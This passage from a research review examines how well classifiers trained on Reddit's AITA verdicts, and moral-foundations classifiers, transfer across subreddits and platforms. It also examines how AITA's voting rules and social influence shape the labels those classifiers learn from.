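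Part of this concentration must reflect how much people post. If two users have the same share of negative judgments, the one with 1,000 judgments will have about twenty times as many negative ones as the one with 50. The researchers therefore also tested whether each user's share of negative judgments was higher than chance would explain. By this measure, r/confessions, r/changemyview and r/TrueOffMyChest had more comments from negatively judged users, while r/CasualConversation and r/legaladvice had fewer.

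The result for r/confessions is plausible, since people go there to admit to things they think were wrong. The result for r/changemyview is more doubtful. "You" and "because" are among the five words most typical of blaming comments on AITA, but people also use them to disagree. For example, "You're wrong because those figures are from 2005" disputes a claim without calling anyone a bad person. Judge-BERT was also trained only on top-level comments about personal stories, and here it had to classify replies to replies.

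A modest rise in false alarms would be enough to skew the test. Suppose that 20% of replies on every forum blame the person they answer. With its AITA error rates, Judge-BERT would label 23% of replies as blaming. If it wrongly flagged a quarter of the non-blaming replies on an argumentative forum, the figure there would be 37%, or about 18 of a typical user's 50 judgments. The probability of 18 or more by chance at a rate of 23% is about 0.03, below the researchers' cutoff of 0.05, so an ordinary member of the forum would count as a negatively judged user just for taking part in arguments.

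Botzer and colleagues examined the posts of negatively judged users and described three types of user. "Explainers" reply to one critic after another to argue that what they did wasn't so bad. Users with a "stubborn opinion" refuse to accept the majority's view, for example on r/changemyview. "Returners" post the same situation repeatedly in the hope of a better response. One returner kept asking for advice about a partner's pregnancy, and commenters found the earlier posts and used them against the user.

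These descriptions come from reading the threads, so they depend less on the classifier's accuracy than the percentages do. They also reveal a weakness in the statistical test, which treats a user's 50 judgments as independent. Many explainers had written only a few posts, each with many comments defending themselves, so most of their 50 judgments could come from the same people in one argument. The test could therefore flag someone for one bad argument, even if people don't generally disapprove of them.

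### The gap between men and women

Posters on r/relationships and r/relationship_advice give their age and gender in the title, such as "[M27]" for a 27-year-old man. Botzer and colleagues used these tags to find 666,097 posts by adults with a known gender, then labelled the posts with Judge-BERT.

| Subreddit | Men's posts | Judged negatively | Women's posts | Judged negatively |
|---|---|---|---|---|
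| r/relationships | 213,547 | 34.8% | 295,013 | 26.7% |
| r/relationship_advice | 79,697 | 33.0% | 77,840 | 26.6% |

They reported that being male goes with a 46% increase in negative judgments on r/relationships and a 35% increase on r/relationship_advice. These are increases in odds, the share of posts judged negatively divided by the share judged positively. On r/relationships, the share judged negatively is 34.8% for men and 26.7% for women, which gives odds of 0.53 and 0.36, a difference of about 46%. Most readers would take "a 46% increase" to refer to the share judged negatively, which is only 30% higher for men, or eight percentage points. On r/relationship_advice, that share is 24% higher for men. Age made little difference, with each additional year raising the odds by less than 1%.

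With so many posts, sampling error is negligible. The classifier's errors matter more, and their effect depends on whether they are the same for men and women. If Judge-BERT's error rates for both groups match its rates on AITA, the correction for prevalence shift gives true shares of 35.7% for men and 24.9% for women, a gap of nearly 11 points. The uncorrected gap is smaller because equal error rates make a real gap look smaller.

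Unequal error rates can create a gap or hide one. The two invented cases below have the same figures for women, calculated with the AITA error rates.

| | Truly blamed | Recall | False positive rate | Reported as blamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, both cases | 25% | 0.835 | 0.079 | 26.8% |
| Men, more false alarms | 25% | 0.835 | 0.186 | 34.8% |
| Men, more missed blame | 35% | 0.62 | 0.079 | 26.8% |

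In the case with more false alarms, the classifier produces almost exactly the gap that Botzer and colleagues found, even though commenters blame men and women equally often. It produces no gap in the case with more missed blame, although commenters there blame men far more often.

False alarms could plausibly be more common in replies to men. O'Brien compared posts mentioning a mother, a father, a male partner or a female partner in *AITA for making this?*, a public dataset of about 63,000 AITA posts. Only mentions of a wife or girlfriend were associated with more verdicts against the poster, and the effect was small. Replies to those posts would often mention her too, so a comment classifier might learn to treat "your girlfriend" as a slight sign of blame. On r/relationships, where most of the men are presumably writing about girlfriends, it would then flag some neutral advice to them as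 blame.

A related classifier relies on words like these. The post classifier that Stagkos Efstathiadis and colleagues trained on AITA predicted "at fault" for 53% of the posts containing a noun for a woman or girl, but only 25% of those containing "dad". That model classifies posts rather than replies, so this is only a reason to suspect that Judge-BERT also relies on such words.

The same classifier labelled both subreddits, so any bias in it would appear in both, and their similar gaps don't independently confirm each other. Hand-labelling about 200 replies to each gender could check for such bias. If the false positive rates really were 0.186 for men and 0.079 for women, a sample of that size would reveal the difference four times out of five.

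Even a perfect classifier would not explain why men receive more blame, since men and women may describe different behaviour. *Moral Judgments in Online Discourse are not Biased by Gender* addresses that question on AITA itself.

### A failed transfer to film reviews

In *Can Machines Detect if you're a Jerk?*, Sarat, Kaundinya and two other Georgia Tech students trained BERT and two related models, RoBERTa and ALBERT, to classify posts in O'Brien's dataset. They then tested an ALBERT model on a much less similar task, telling praise from criticism in SST-2, a standard collection of sentences from film reviews. It was right 47% of the time. After further training on the reviews, it reached 51%, compared with 89% for an ordinary ALBERT model.

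This is weak evidence that moral judgment doesn't transfer, because the model had probably learned nothing to transfer. Four of the twelve training runs, two with RoBERTa and two with ALBERT, ended with the same accuracy on AITA, 73.55%. Different networks are very unlikely to make the same number of mistakes on some 6,000 test posts unless they all give the same answer every time. That answer would be "not at fault", since roughly three quarters of AITA posts carry that verdict. The students reported that the class imbalance had produced high accuracy with low F1 scores.

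The result after further training supports the same conclusion. An ordinary ALBERT model learns to sort film reviews well, so a model that stays at chance after training on them has probably been damaged by its earlier training, regardless of the subject of that training. Praise for a film is also not a moral verdict. The students said a dataset closer to AITA might have given better results, but they couldn't find one with published scores.

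### Why there has been no second attempt

Later researchers have used AITA heavily without repeating Botzer and colleagues' work on other subreddits. *AITA Generating Moral Judgements of the Crowd with Reasoning* (2023), which trains models to write comments, describes earlier work as classifying posts or comments within the subreddit.

Two well-known projects did not test whether a model trained on AITA's verdicts can tell if a reply on another forum blames someone. *Social Chemistry 101* (2020), a dataset of everyday social rules, takes 30,000 situations from the titles of AITA posts but leaves out the community's verdicts, so a model trained on it does not learn whom AITA would blame. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) describes Delphi, a model that judges short descriptions of actions. With 100 training examples per task, Delphi adapted to ETHICS, a set of tests based on ideas such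 as justice and duty, better than two general-purpose models did. This is encouraging for moral knowledge in general, but ETHICS consists of written test questions, not forum replies, and Delphi had already trained on some of the short scenarios in ETHICS.

Botzer and colleagues did not release their data, which *Morality in the mundane* lists among the nonpublic AITA datasets. Stagkos Efstathiadis and colleagues have since published theirs, so anyone could now train a similar model and test it on a few hundred hand-labelled replies from r/relationships.

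## How much accuracy is lost between Reddit, Twitter and Facebook?

Researchers have measured the accuracy lost between Reddit, Twitter and Facebook only for classifiers that detect moral foundations, such as care and fairness. No published study appears to have tested a verdict classifier on labelled text from outside Reddit. Russo and colleagues' newer verdict dataset, with 684,360 comments on 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024, also comes entirely from Reddit's AITA forum.

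The results for moral foundations still help predict how well verdict classifiers will transfer, because researchers fine-tune the same networks, usually BERT, on the same sort of informal text. If a network trained on Reddit misses appeals to care on Twitter because people there write in fragments, it will probably miss blame for the same reason. The size of the loss may differ, though. Trained annotators label the foundations, so the standard stays fairly constant between platforms. The standard behind verdicts may change from one platform to another (concept shift), which would add to the loss. But verdicts might transfer better, because people often state blame outright, while an appeal to loyalty can be hard to spot.

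### Two hand-labelled collections

Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues assembled 35,108 tweets for the *Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus* (MFTC) on seven topics: Black Lives Matter, All Lives Matter, the 2015 Baltimore protests, the 2016 US election, Hurricane Sandy, #MeToo and a set of tweets collected for research on hate speech. The corpus has eleven labels: "non-moral" and separate labels for the virtue and the vice in each foundation, such as care and harm or fairness and cheating.

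The annotators were 13 undergraduates at the University of Southern California, ten of whom described themselves as liberal to some degree. At least three annotators read each tweet, and a label counted if at least half of that tweet's readers chose it. They often disagreed: Fleiss's kappa, a measure of agreement (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), ranged from 0.16 on All Lives Matter tweets to 0.38 on Black Lives Matter tweets. Kappa tends to be low for rare labels, and an adjusted version gives higher figures (for the "care" label on All Lives Matter tweets, 0.64 instead of 0.25). The researchers chose not to push for more agreement because they regard moral sentiment as subjective and didn't want annotator training to hide real differences between readers.

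The corpus is also much richer in moral language than Twitter itself, because its tweets weren't picked at random. For each topic, it combines the 500 tweets that a word-similarity program scored highest on each virtue and vice with 500 that had unremarkable scores. A classifier that raises few false alarms on this corpus could therefore raise many more on ordinary tweets.

The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus (MFRC) has 16,123 comments from 12 subreddits on US politics, French politics and everyday morality. The everyday morality group includes AITA, r/relationship_advice, r/confession and r/nostalgia. At least three trained annotators labelled each comment.

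The Reddit labels differ from the Twitter labels in ways that affect any comparison. On Reddit, virtue and vice share one label, so a comment condemning cruelty is labeled "care", whereas a tweet doing the same is labeled "harm". The Reddit labels also split fairness into equality and proportionality (people getting what they deserve), and add "thin morality" for comments with some moral tone but no clear moral foundation. A comment that only says "you were wrong to do that", the kind closest to an AITA verdict, would probably be labeled "thin morality".

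The size of the Reddit corpus depends on how researchers prepare it. *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (2025) uses 17,886 comments, 39% of them from the everyday group, and counts a foundation as present if any single annotator marked it. Other researchers require half the annotators to have marked it and end up with 13,995 comments.

All the published transfer scores pool the 12 subreddits, so they don't show how well the classifiers perform on AITA in particular. A Twitter-trained classifier that did reasonably well on r/politics and badly on AITA could get the same average as one that did equally well on both.

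### Moving a classifier in both directions

Naranbat, Mohammadi Ziabari and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test in *Fairness Metric Design Exploration in Multi-Domain Moral Sentiment Classification using Transformer-Based Models*. They fine-tuned BERT and DistilBERT, a smaller, faster version of BERT, on each corpus. Within a platform, they trained on 80% of the corpus and tested on a held-out 10%; across platforms, they trained on all of one corpus and tested on all of the other. The two models' overall scores never differed by more than 0.004, so the figures here are for DistilBERT only.

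Naranbat and colleagues' main measure is *micro-F1*, which pools the decisions on every label into a single F1 score, so common labels count for more. The Twitter-trained model scored 0.772 on Twitter and 0.623 on Reddit. The Reddit-trained model scored 0.687 on Reddit and 0.672 on Twitter. They report losses of 14.9% and 1.5%, but these are percentage-point differences (the first is a relative fall of 19%). They suggest that a model learns something more general from Reddit's longer and more varied discussions.

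The scores for each label look very different:

| F1 | Reddit-trained, on Reddit | Twitter-trained, on Reddit | Twitter-trained, on Twitter | Reddit-trained, on Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Care | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Fairness | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| Loyalty | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Non-moral | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Average of the four foundations | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
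| Micro-F1 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.67 |

On Reddit, the Twitter-trained model found 4% of the comments about care, 5% of those about fairness, 3% of those about loyalty and 1% of those about authority. It barely detected moral foundations, but its micro-F1 was still 0.62.

Its few flags for care were mostly right, with a precision of 0.79, but its recall was so low that someone using it to count appeals to care on Reddit would report about a twentieth of the true number. This pattern suggests that the model could still partly distinguish care, but probably gave Reddit comments scores too low to cross the cut-off for a flag. A lower cut-off might have recovered many of them, but Naranbat and colleagues didn't report that test.

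The Reddit-trained model did much better on Twitter, with recall between 0.21 for authority and 0.38 for care. Its count of tweets about care would be about 84% of the true number, and its counts for authority and loyalty would be a little under half. The 84% overstates how well it identified tweets about care, because more than half of the tweets it flagged were wrong, and these errors offset many of the tweets it missed.

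### Why the loss from Reddit to Twitter looks so small

The published tables show three reasons why the Reddit-trained model lost only 1.5 points. It learned something robust, it started from a low score, and the non-moral label hides some of the damage.

The Reddit-trained model's low starting score matters because Naranbat and colleagues compare each model with its own score on its home platform. Reddit is the harder corpus, so a model trained there has less room to drop. But a researcher who wants to study Twitter could instead train a classifier on labelled tweets, which scores 0.772. The Reddit-trained model scores 10.0 points lower than that on Twitter. On Reddit, the Twitter-trained model scores 6.4 points lower than the Reddit-trained one. The Reddit-trained model therefore loses more when compared with a model trained on the target platform, while the Twitter-trained model loses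 more when each is compared with its own home score.

But micro-F1 is a poor measure of the loss whichever baseline one picks, because most of the texts are non-moral. On Reddit, the Twitter-trained model labelled nearly everything "non-moral", with a recall of 0.98 and a precision of 0.65, which implies that about 65% of the comments were non-moral. A program that always answered "non-moral" would have an F1 of 0.79 on that label, the same as the Twitter-trained model, and a micro-F1 above 0.6. The 6.4 points lost on Reddit are therefore nearly all that training on Reddit had gained over a constant answer.

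Naranbat and colleagues also report the *exact match ratio*, the share of texts for which a model gets every label right. On Reddit, it is 0.643 for the Twitter-trained model and 0.645 for the Reddit-trained model. The two scores are nearly equal even though the Twitter-trained model finds almost no moral foundations and the Reddit-trained model finds about half of the comments on care.

Averaged over the four foundations, the Reddit-trained model has an F1 of 0.37 on Twitter, about two thirds of the 0.56 that a Twitter-trained model achieves. The Twitter-trained model keeps only about 15% of the Reddit-trained model's F1 on Reddit, scoring 0.07 against 0.46. The Reddit-trained model transferred better in this experiment, but its loss of about a third on the foundations is much larger than 1.5 points suggests.

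### What merging the labels did

To compare the corpora, Naranbat and colleagues had to give them the same labels. They combined equality and proportionality into fairness, and kept only care, fairness, loyalty, authority and non-moral. They excluded texts with any other label, including purity, thin morality and all the vice labels in the Twitter corpus.

Hoover and colleagues counted 13,337 vice labels and 9,314 virtue labels in the Twitter data, so removing the vices discarded most of its moral labels. A model trained on the rest saw tweets urging people to care for one another, but none labelled as condemning harm. It was then tested on Reddit, where "care" covers both. Data preparation alone therefore creates a concept shift, because a text condemning cruelty counts as care in the Reddit data but not in the Twitter data.

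The mismatch also favours the Reddit-trained model, which learned the broad meaning of care and was tested on the narrow one. At least part of the asymmetry between the two directions may come from this mismatch rather than from how people write on Reddit.

How large a part can be estimated roughly. Preniqi, Ghinassi and colleagues (2024), in *MoralBERT*, needed separate virtues and vices for Reddit, so they split each foundation with VADER, a program that scores how positive a text sounds. About 42% of the care comments came out as virtue. Suppose that the Twitter-trained model missed every vice comment on Reddit but found the virtue comments as often as it did on Twitter:

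| | Recall on Twitter | Virtue share on Reddit | Expected recall on Reddit | Actual recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 0.38 | 48% | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| Care | 0.54 | 42% | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| Fairness | 0.62 | 43% | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| Loyalty | 0.53 | 56% | 0.30 | 0.03 |

The missing vices could account for about half of the fall in recall, or somewhat more. VADER's split is crude, since a comment can condemn someone in cheerful words. But for the missing vices to explain the whole drop for care, only about 7% of Reddit's care comments could be about virtue, which seems unlikely.

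Naranbat and colleagues merged Reddit's two fairness labels into one, and F1 for fairness on Reddit still fell from 0.50 to 0.10. F1 for authority, care and loyalty, which had not been split, fell just as steeply. These results weaken an earlier explanation in *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024), which describes a previous experiment that moved BERT between the two corpora and attributes the difficulty mainly to Reddit's split fairness labels.

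*The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* merges each virtue with its vice into a single label. Doing the same here would avoid the mismatch without discarding most of the moral tweets. Rerunning the transfer test with merged labels would take little effort and would show how much of the asymmetry remains.

### A consistency score that cannot fail

Naranbat and colleagues also examined which foundations a classifier treats alike on both platforms. They used two measures from fairness research, comparing platforms instead of groups of people. The *demographic parity difference* is the gap between the platforms in the share of texts flagged. The *equalised odds difference* is the larger of the gaps in recall and false positive rate.

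They report that authority is the least consistent foundation, with differences of 0.22 and 0.40, and loyalty the most consistent. Their own recall figures contradict this. An equalised odds difference can't be smaller than the gap in recall, but for care and loyalty it is:

| | Recall, Reddit-trained on Twitter | Recall, Twitter-trained on Reddit | Gap in recall | Published equalised odds difference |
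|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Care | 0.38 | 0.04 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Fairness | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Loyalty | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Non-moral | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.14 | 0.34 |

The most likely explanation is that the rows are in the wrong order. Each foundation's gap in recall appears in the last column, usually beside a different label. The remaining value, 0.40, fits the non-moral label, whose published precision and recall imply a gap of about that size in false positive rates. The figures for BERT fit the same reordering. If this is right, the non-moral label differs most between the platforms, and the most consistent label is authority, not loyalty as reported.

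The size of the parity difference supports the same conclusion. For authority to have a difference of 0.22, the Reddit-trained model would have to label at least 22% of all tweets as being about authority. Given the model's precision and recall, nearly half of the tweets would then have to be about authority, but Hoover and colleagues' annotators found it in fewer than 5%.

Naranbat and colleagues derive a new measure, Moral Fairness Consistency, which is 1 minus the parity difference. For each label, the parity difference is the absolute difference between the shares of texts flagged in the two directions of transfer. The two measures would therefore have a perfect negative correlation on any data, but they present this correlation, −1.000 across five labels, as evidence that the new measure is valid.

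A classifier that never flags authority on either platform would also get a perfect score of 1 on this measure. If the rows are indeed out of order, this nearly happened, because the highest score in the study, 0.97, belongs to authority, which the models found in 21% of cases on Twitter and 1% on Reddit. The calculation also compares two different models, each on the platform it wasn't trained on, so it can't show whether any one model behaves the same way on both platforms.

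### Facebook

Preniqi and colleagues added a third platform, Facebook. They used 20,628 tweets, 13,995 Reddit comments and 1,509 Facebook posts for and against vaccination. Nine researchers who knew the theory labelled the Facebook posts, with an agreement (kappa) of 0.32. Preniqi's team trained a separate BERT model for each of the ten virtues and vices, and gave rare labels extra weight.

A classifier trained on 80% of the combined Reddit, Twitter and Facebook collections and tested on the rest had an average F1 of 0.45 on the moral labels. When it was trained only on Twitter and Reddit and tested on Facebook, the average was 0.22. A version with domain-adversarial training, which discourages the network from using features that reveal the platform, scored 0.48 and 0.24 in the same two tests.

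F1 seems to fall by half on Facebook, but the two tests aren't directly comparable. Facebook supplied only 4% of the combined data, so the F1 of 0.45 is almost entirely a score for Twitter and Reddit. Nobody trained and tested a model on Facebook alone, so the drop may just mean that Facebook posts are harder to classify. GPT-4, prompted without any training examples, also did worse on Facebook than on a mixed sample, though its score fell much less.

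How common each label is also affects F1. A program that flags every text for a foundation has perfect recall, and its precision equals the share of texts with that label, so it scores higher where the label is common. The label counts that Preniqi and colleagues published make it possible to work out this floor:

| Average F1 over ten virtues and vices | Mixed platforms | Facebook |
|---|---|---|
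| MoralBERT | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Flagging every text | 0.10 | 0.16 |

On Facebook, MoralBERT's lead over a baseline that flags every post shrinks from 0.35 to 0.06. Its scores for cheating, betrayal and authority are within 0.02 of the baseline's. It does better on care, where it scores 0.48 and the baseline scores 0.38, and on loyalty, where it scores 0.18 and the baseline scores 0.05, though only 40 of the Facebook posts have the loyalty label.

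Preniqi and colleagues ran a separate test for a sixth foundation, liberty, and its vice, oppression. They had labels for these only on Facebook and on the tweets about Black Lives Matter and the 2016 election. The models trained on tweets had F1 scores of 0.19 for liberty and 0.05 for oppression on Facebook, where flagging every post would score 0.17 and 0.08. The models trained on Facebook scored 0.59 for liberty on the tweets, but flagging every tweet would score about the same because at least 40% of them have the liberty label.

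### Platform or topic?

In these experiments, the topic changes along with the platform. The Facebook posts are about vaccines, the tweets are about protests, an election and a hurricane, and many of the Reddit comments are about family quarrels. A classifier would probably lose some of this accuracy if it moved between two topics on the same site.

Scores within Twitter vary enough to make this plausible. Hoover and colleagues trained and tested an older kind of neural network on each topic separately. Its F1 for care was 0.78 on tweets about Hurricane Sandy, where people were offering help to victims, and 0.26 on tweets about the Baltimore protests. They warn that moral language is often specific to its subject. Freddie Gray's death in police custody led to the Baltimore protests, and his name probably has a different moral meaning in tweets supporting Black Lives Matter than in tweets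 supporting All Lives Matter.

A model can also use the topic as a shortcut. About 90% of the tweets in the hate speech set are non-moral, compared with 19% of those about Hurricane Sandy. When the training and test data both contain all seven topics, a model can raise its score by recognising which tweets are about the hurricane. This shortcut doesn't help on Reddit, so some of the 0.772 that Naranbat and colleagues measured on Twitter may come from recognising topics rather than detecting moral foundations. Training on six topics and testing on the seventh would give a fairer baseline for measuring the loss between platforms.

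*A Data Fusion Framework for Multi-Domain Morality Learning* (2023) partly tests whether staying on one platform helps, because it includes a transfer between two sets of tweets. BERT trained on the MFTC scored 0.49 on tweets about Covid-19 and 0.13 on news articles, but the news articles seem to be harder in general, since a method that only compares texts with lists of moral words also dropped, from 0.43 to 0.17. Sharing a platform didn't help in the opposite direction, where BERT trained on the Covid-19 tweets scored 0.20 on the MFTC, slightly below BERT trained on news (0.22) and far below the word lists (0.38).

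More recent models have done better on unfamiliar text, though none of the three papers described here predicts verdicts. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (2023) takes a model trained on tweets, Reddit comments and news and tests it on 320 arguments from two debate websites. *MoVa* (2025) tests prompts for language models on five new kinds of text, and *Less Is Moral* (2026) reports strong results across domains for a model called CHARM.

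Mformer's scores on the debate arguments, between 0.81 and 0.86, can't be compared directly with an F1 of 0.07 because they are AUC scores. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen text with the label above one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. It doesn't depend on the cut-off for flagging a text. A model that ranks texts well but scores them all too low can therefore have a high AUC and still flag almost none of the texts that have the label, which may be what happened to the Twitter-trained model on Reddit.

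## How do a community's rules and voting shape its verdicts?

The official verdict on an AITA post depends on what members think of the story, but also on which questions the forum accepts, how readers can answer them, when voting closes and how the forum combines votes into a single label. A post classifier trained on these verdicts learns the results of this whole procedure, and other platforms have different procedures or none.

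### From a quarrel to an official label

AITA's rules ban debate and describe the forum as "NOT an advice sub", as Cannon, Crouse and colleagues noted in *Don't Downvote A$$$$$$!!* (2021). People who already know they behaved badly and want help making amends therefore have little reason to post there.

Readers are supposed to answer with one of the tags, but many don't. Chen and colleagues describe a collection of AITA threads up to April 2020 in which about 15 million top-level comments yielded just over 7 million verdicts. A tag in a reply to another comment doesn't count towards the label.

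Readers then upvote the verdicts they agree with. The rules reserve downvotes for spam, harassment and off-topic comments, so a comment that half the readers reject can still finish first if enough of the others like it. Earlier comments also have more time to collect votes. A comment from the first hour has 17 hours before the label appears, while one from the seventeenth hour has one hour. The forum never updates the label after that.

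Accounts conflict on how the verdict is calculated. According to Nguyen and colleagues, a bot copies the tag of the highest-scoring comment. Goglia, Vega and Gandelli (2025), in *Influence of the majority group on individual judgments in online spontaneous conversations*, describe an algorithm that adds up the upvotes on all the comments with each tag. Suppose one NTA comment has 900 votes and three YTA comments have 400 each. The first method gives NTA, and the second gives YTA by 1,200 votes to 900. It is hard to tell from old threads which account is right, because researchers download the vote totals at the time of collection, not at the 18-hour mark. The two methods should agree on most lopsided posts, so the uncertainty mainly affects close ones.

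With four tags, the winner also doesn't need a majority. If NTA gets 40% of the votes, YTA 35% and ESH 25%, the official verdict is NTA. A researcher who then combines the tags into two classes records "not at fault", although YTA and ESH, which both mean the poster was at fault, got 60% of the votes. Combining the tags before counting, as Chen and colleagues did with comments, would give the thread the opposite label.

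Reducing each thread to its winning verdict also explains why blame is more common in comments than in official verdicts. In the collection that Chen and colleagues used, 36% of the extracted verdicts blamed the poster. If that share were the same on every post, no post would get an at-fault label. Posts get that label only because some attract much more blame than others.

The share of verdicts that blame the poster also depends on which posts researchers collect. Among the most popular posts of one month, Cannon and colleagues found eight NTA labels for every YTA label, so about 11% blamed the poster. In Goglia and colleagues' data, where threads average about 1,000 comments, YTA and ESH together make up 15%, compared with 20% in the bot's figures for all posts. A classifier trained on popular threads therefore learns from a different balance of verdicts than AITA has overall, even before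 it is applied to another platform.

### Do later commenters follow the official verdict?

Once the label appears beside the title, newcomers can see the community's verdict before they comment. Goglia and colleagues studied whether this changes newcomers' own verdicts. They collected 6,366 threads with about 6.4 million comments, then kept the 4,695 threads that had at least 50 comments posted after the first 18 hours.

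Only 1% of users came back to give another verdict after the label appeared. The study therefore compares early commenters with later ones and can't show whether anyone changed their mind.

In a test on 800 threads, the researchers split the last 100 comments before each thread's label into two groups of 50 and took the first 50 comments after it as a third group. They compared how the share of each tag varied across threads, using a statistic that is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. The two groups before the label were almost identical, with values between 0.01 and 0.03. The groups just before and just after the label differed more, with values from 0.14 for YTA to 0.38 for comments without a verdict.

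A second test measured the size of the change. The researchers fitted one straight line to the share of each tag in the 12 hours before the label and another to the 12 hours after it. The gap between the lines at the 18-hour mark is the estimated jump, in percentage points:

| Official verdict | YTA comments | NTA comments | ESH comments | NAH comments | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YTA | +1.26 | −0.41 | +0.01 | −0.07 | −0.74 |
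| NTA | −0.23 | +0.75 | −0.06 | −0.06 | −0.36 |
| ESH | −0.20 | −0.27 | −0.42 | +0.14 | +0.85 |
| NAH | −0.23 | +4.52 | −0.04 | +0.51 | −4.68 |

This table swaps the published rows for NTA and NAH because they are almost certainly reversed in the original. The published version lists 2.1 million comments in NAH threads and 60,000 in NTA threads, but the same researchers count 5,189 threads with an NTA verdict and only 187 with NAH.

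Goglia and colleagues emphasise "anti-conformity", meaning that newcomers diverge from the majority. Disagreement within threads did not fall after the label appeared, and the official tag became less common in comments on ESH and NAH threads over the following hours. But most classifiers use only two classes, and when the comments are grouped that way, the jumps after the label appears look more like mild conformity. The share of comments blaming the poster rises by about 1.3 percentage points on YTA threads, and the share clearing the poster rises by 0.7 points on NTA threads and 5.0 on NAH threads. Comments shift away from the label only on ESH threads, which make up about 3% of the data.

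The jumps may understate the actual change. The researchers' graph shows running averages, which pool each new comment with all the earlier ones. If the regression used these averages too, a sudden change among newcomers would barely show at first. That could explain why the first test found a clear difference and the second found only small ones.

It is also unclear how much of the change the label caused. When the researchers repeated a related analysis with false deadlines at 6 and 12 hours, the estimated effects were much smaller, which suggests that something happens at 18 hours. However, they warn against interpreting the results causally, because people who arrive late may differ from those who arrive early, and Reddit determines which comments they see first. Early commenters are also an imperfect baseline because they could already read other comments. Later readers may therefore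 have learned little from the official label that they couldn't have learned from the thread.

Commenters who agree with the majority also word their comments differently from those who disagree. Goglia and colleagues used an automatic classifier to detect social signals such as trust, support and power in the comments. Among comments written after the label appeared, those that agreed with the official verdict had 91% higher odds of expressing trust and 46% higher odds of expressing support. Commenters who disagreed were more likely to appeal to power or to what they had in common with others.

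Since 82% of the threads have an NTA verdict, agreeing with the majority usually means clearing the poster. A comment classifier could therefore learn to associate the language of agreement with "not at fault", and that association would weaken on a site where commenters blame most of the people they discuss.

### An experiment on seeing the crowd's opinion

Chen and colleagues tested social influence by randomly assigning people to see different information about AITA's response to a dilemma. They recruited 2,159 adults through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and gave each of them two dilemmas from a set of 135 AITA posts. Participants decided whether the poster was at fault and rated their confidence on a four-point scale. They then saw the information they had been assigned and answered both questions again.

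One group of participants saw how many AITA commenters had agreed and disagreed with them. Another saw how certain the commenters on each side had sounded, and a third saw both. The control group chose a topic for the story instead. None of the groups saw the commenters' arguments.

The researchers counted a judgment as weakened if the participant changed their verdict or became less confident in it.

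| Information shown | Changed verdict | Same verdict, less confident | Total weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 3.2% | 2.1% | 5.3% |
| Certainty of each side | 6.6% | 4.0% | 10.6% |
| Split of opinion | 8.9% | 7.0% | 15.9% |
| Both | 5.2% | 6.9% | 12.1% |

Seeing the split tripled the rate of weakened judgments. The effect on verdicts alone was smaller, with reversals 5.7 percentage points more common than in the control group, and a classifier's training labels record only verdicts. Even without new information, 3.2% of the control group reversed their verdict on the same story within minutes, so a little of the disagreement in AITA data is probably just people being inconsistent.

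Among participants who saw only the split, 27.3% of judgments weakened when the participant was in the minority, compared with 7.9% when they were in the majority. Among those who weren't already at maximum confidence, 25.9% also became more confident after seeing the split, compared with 8.6% in the control group.

Commenters' certainty had a separate effect on participants' judgments. The researchers used a language model to rate how sure each commenter sounded, and its ratings agreed well with those of human experts. When participants saw only how certain each side sounded, 18.5% of judgments weakened if the other side sounded more certain, and 5.3% if their own side sounded at least as certain. The official label doesn't show how certain commenters were. On one post, 54% of commenters blamed the poster, but only 39% of those who did sounded certain, compared with 90% of those who cleared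 the poster.

If people on AITA respond in the same way, early opinions could sometimes decide the label. Suppose that members would divide 52 to 48 in the poster's favour if they judged independently, but the first few comments blame the poster. If those comments persuaded a net 3% of members to switch sides, the verdict would flip. Chen and colleagues give a related reason for counting comments instead of votes: people follow one another, so votes tend to be heavily skewed towards the majority or official verdict.

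The experiment can't show how often this happens. Participants committed to a verdict before they saw anyone else's, while AITA readers may see the top comment before they decide, which could make them easier to sway. AITA readers also see arguments, which could persuade them for good reasons. The researchers deliberately chose divisive posts, and in 105 of the 135, the less common verdict had between 30% and 50% of the comments. On a typical AITA post, fewer people would learn that they were in a minority, so showing them the split would probably have a smaller effect.

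### When outsiders judge AITA's stories

The same experiment comes close to testing concept shift. Participants gave their first verdicts before seeing any information about AITA's, so those verdicts show how a different group judged the same stories.

In the two groups that saw the split, outsiders' first verdicts agreed with AITA's majority 58% of the time (633 of 1,072 in one group and 608 of 1,084 in the other, counted from the study's supplement). Even a classifier that predicted AITA's majority perfectly would therefore have matched an individual outsider's verdict on these stories only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

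Much of this is disagreement that exists within AITA too. The minority verdict had an average share of 34%, so a randomly chosen AITA commenter would agree with the majority about 66% of the time. The outsiders' figure is eight points lower. (A small part of the gap is automatic, since the commenters' own verdicts determine which side is the majority.)

Careless answers are unlikely to explain the gap. About half of the participants' answers would have to be random to lower agreement from 66% to 58%, but 98% of participants passed all three attention checks.

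Several explanations for the gap remain. AITA commenters may agree with one another more because they can see each other's verdicts. They also choose which stories to comment on, while participants had to judge whichever two they received. The two groups are also made up of different people, and 39% of the participants lived in the United States and 24% in South Africa. The gap reflects a true concept shift if participants hold different moral standards, but it reflects the forum's design if AITA commenters were following one another.

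Chen and colleagues don't report how many of the 135 stories would have received the opposite verdict from a majority of participants. Their data should allow a rough estimate, since the stories average 32 first verdicts each. The number of reversed verdicts would be more useful than the 58% for judging a post classifier, which predicts a group's verdict. Individual participants could agree with AITA's majority less often and still, as a group, reach the same verdict on most stories.

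### A forum that asks for advice

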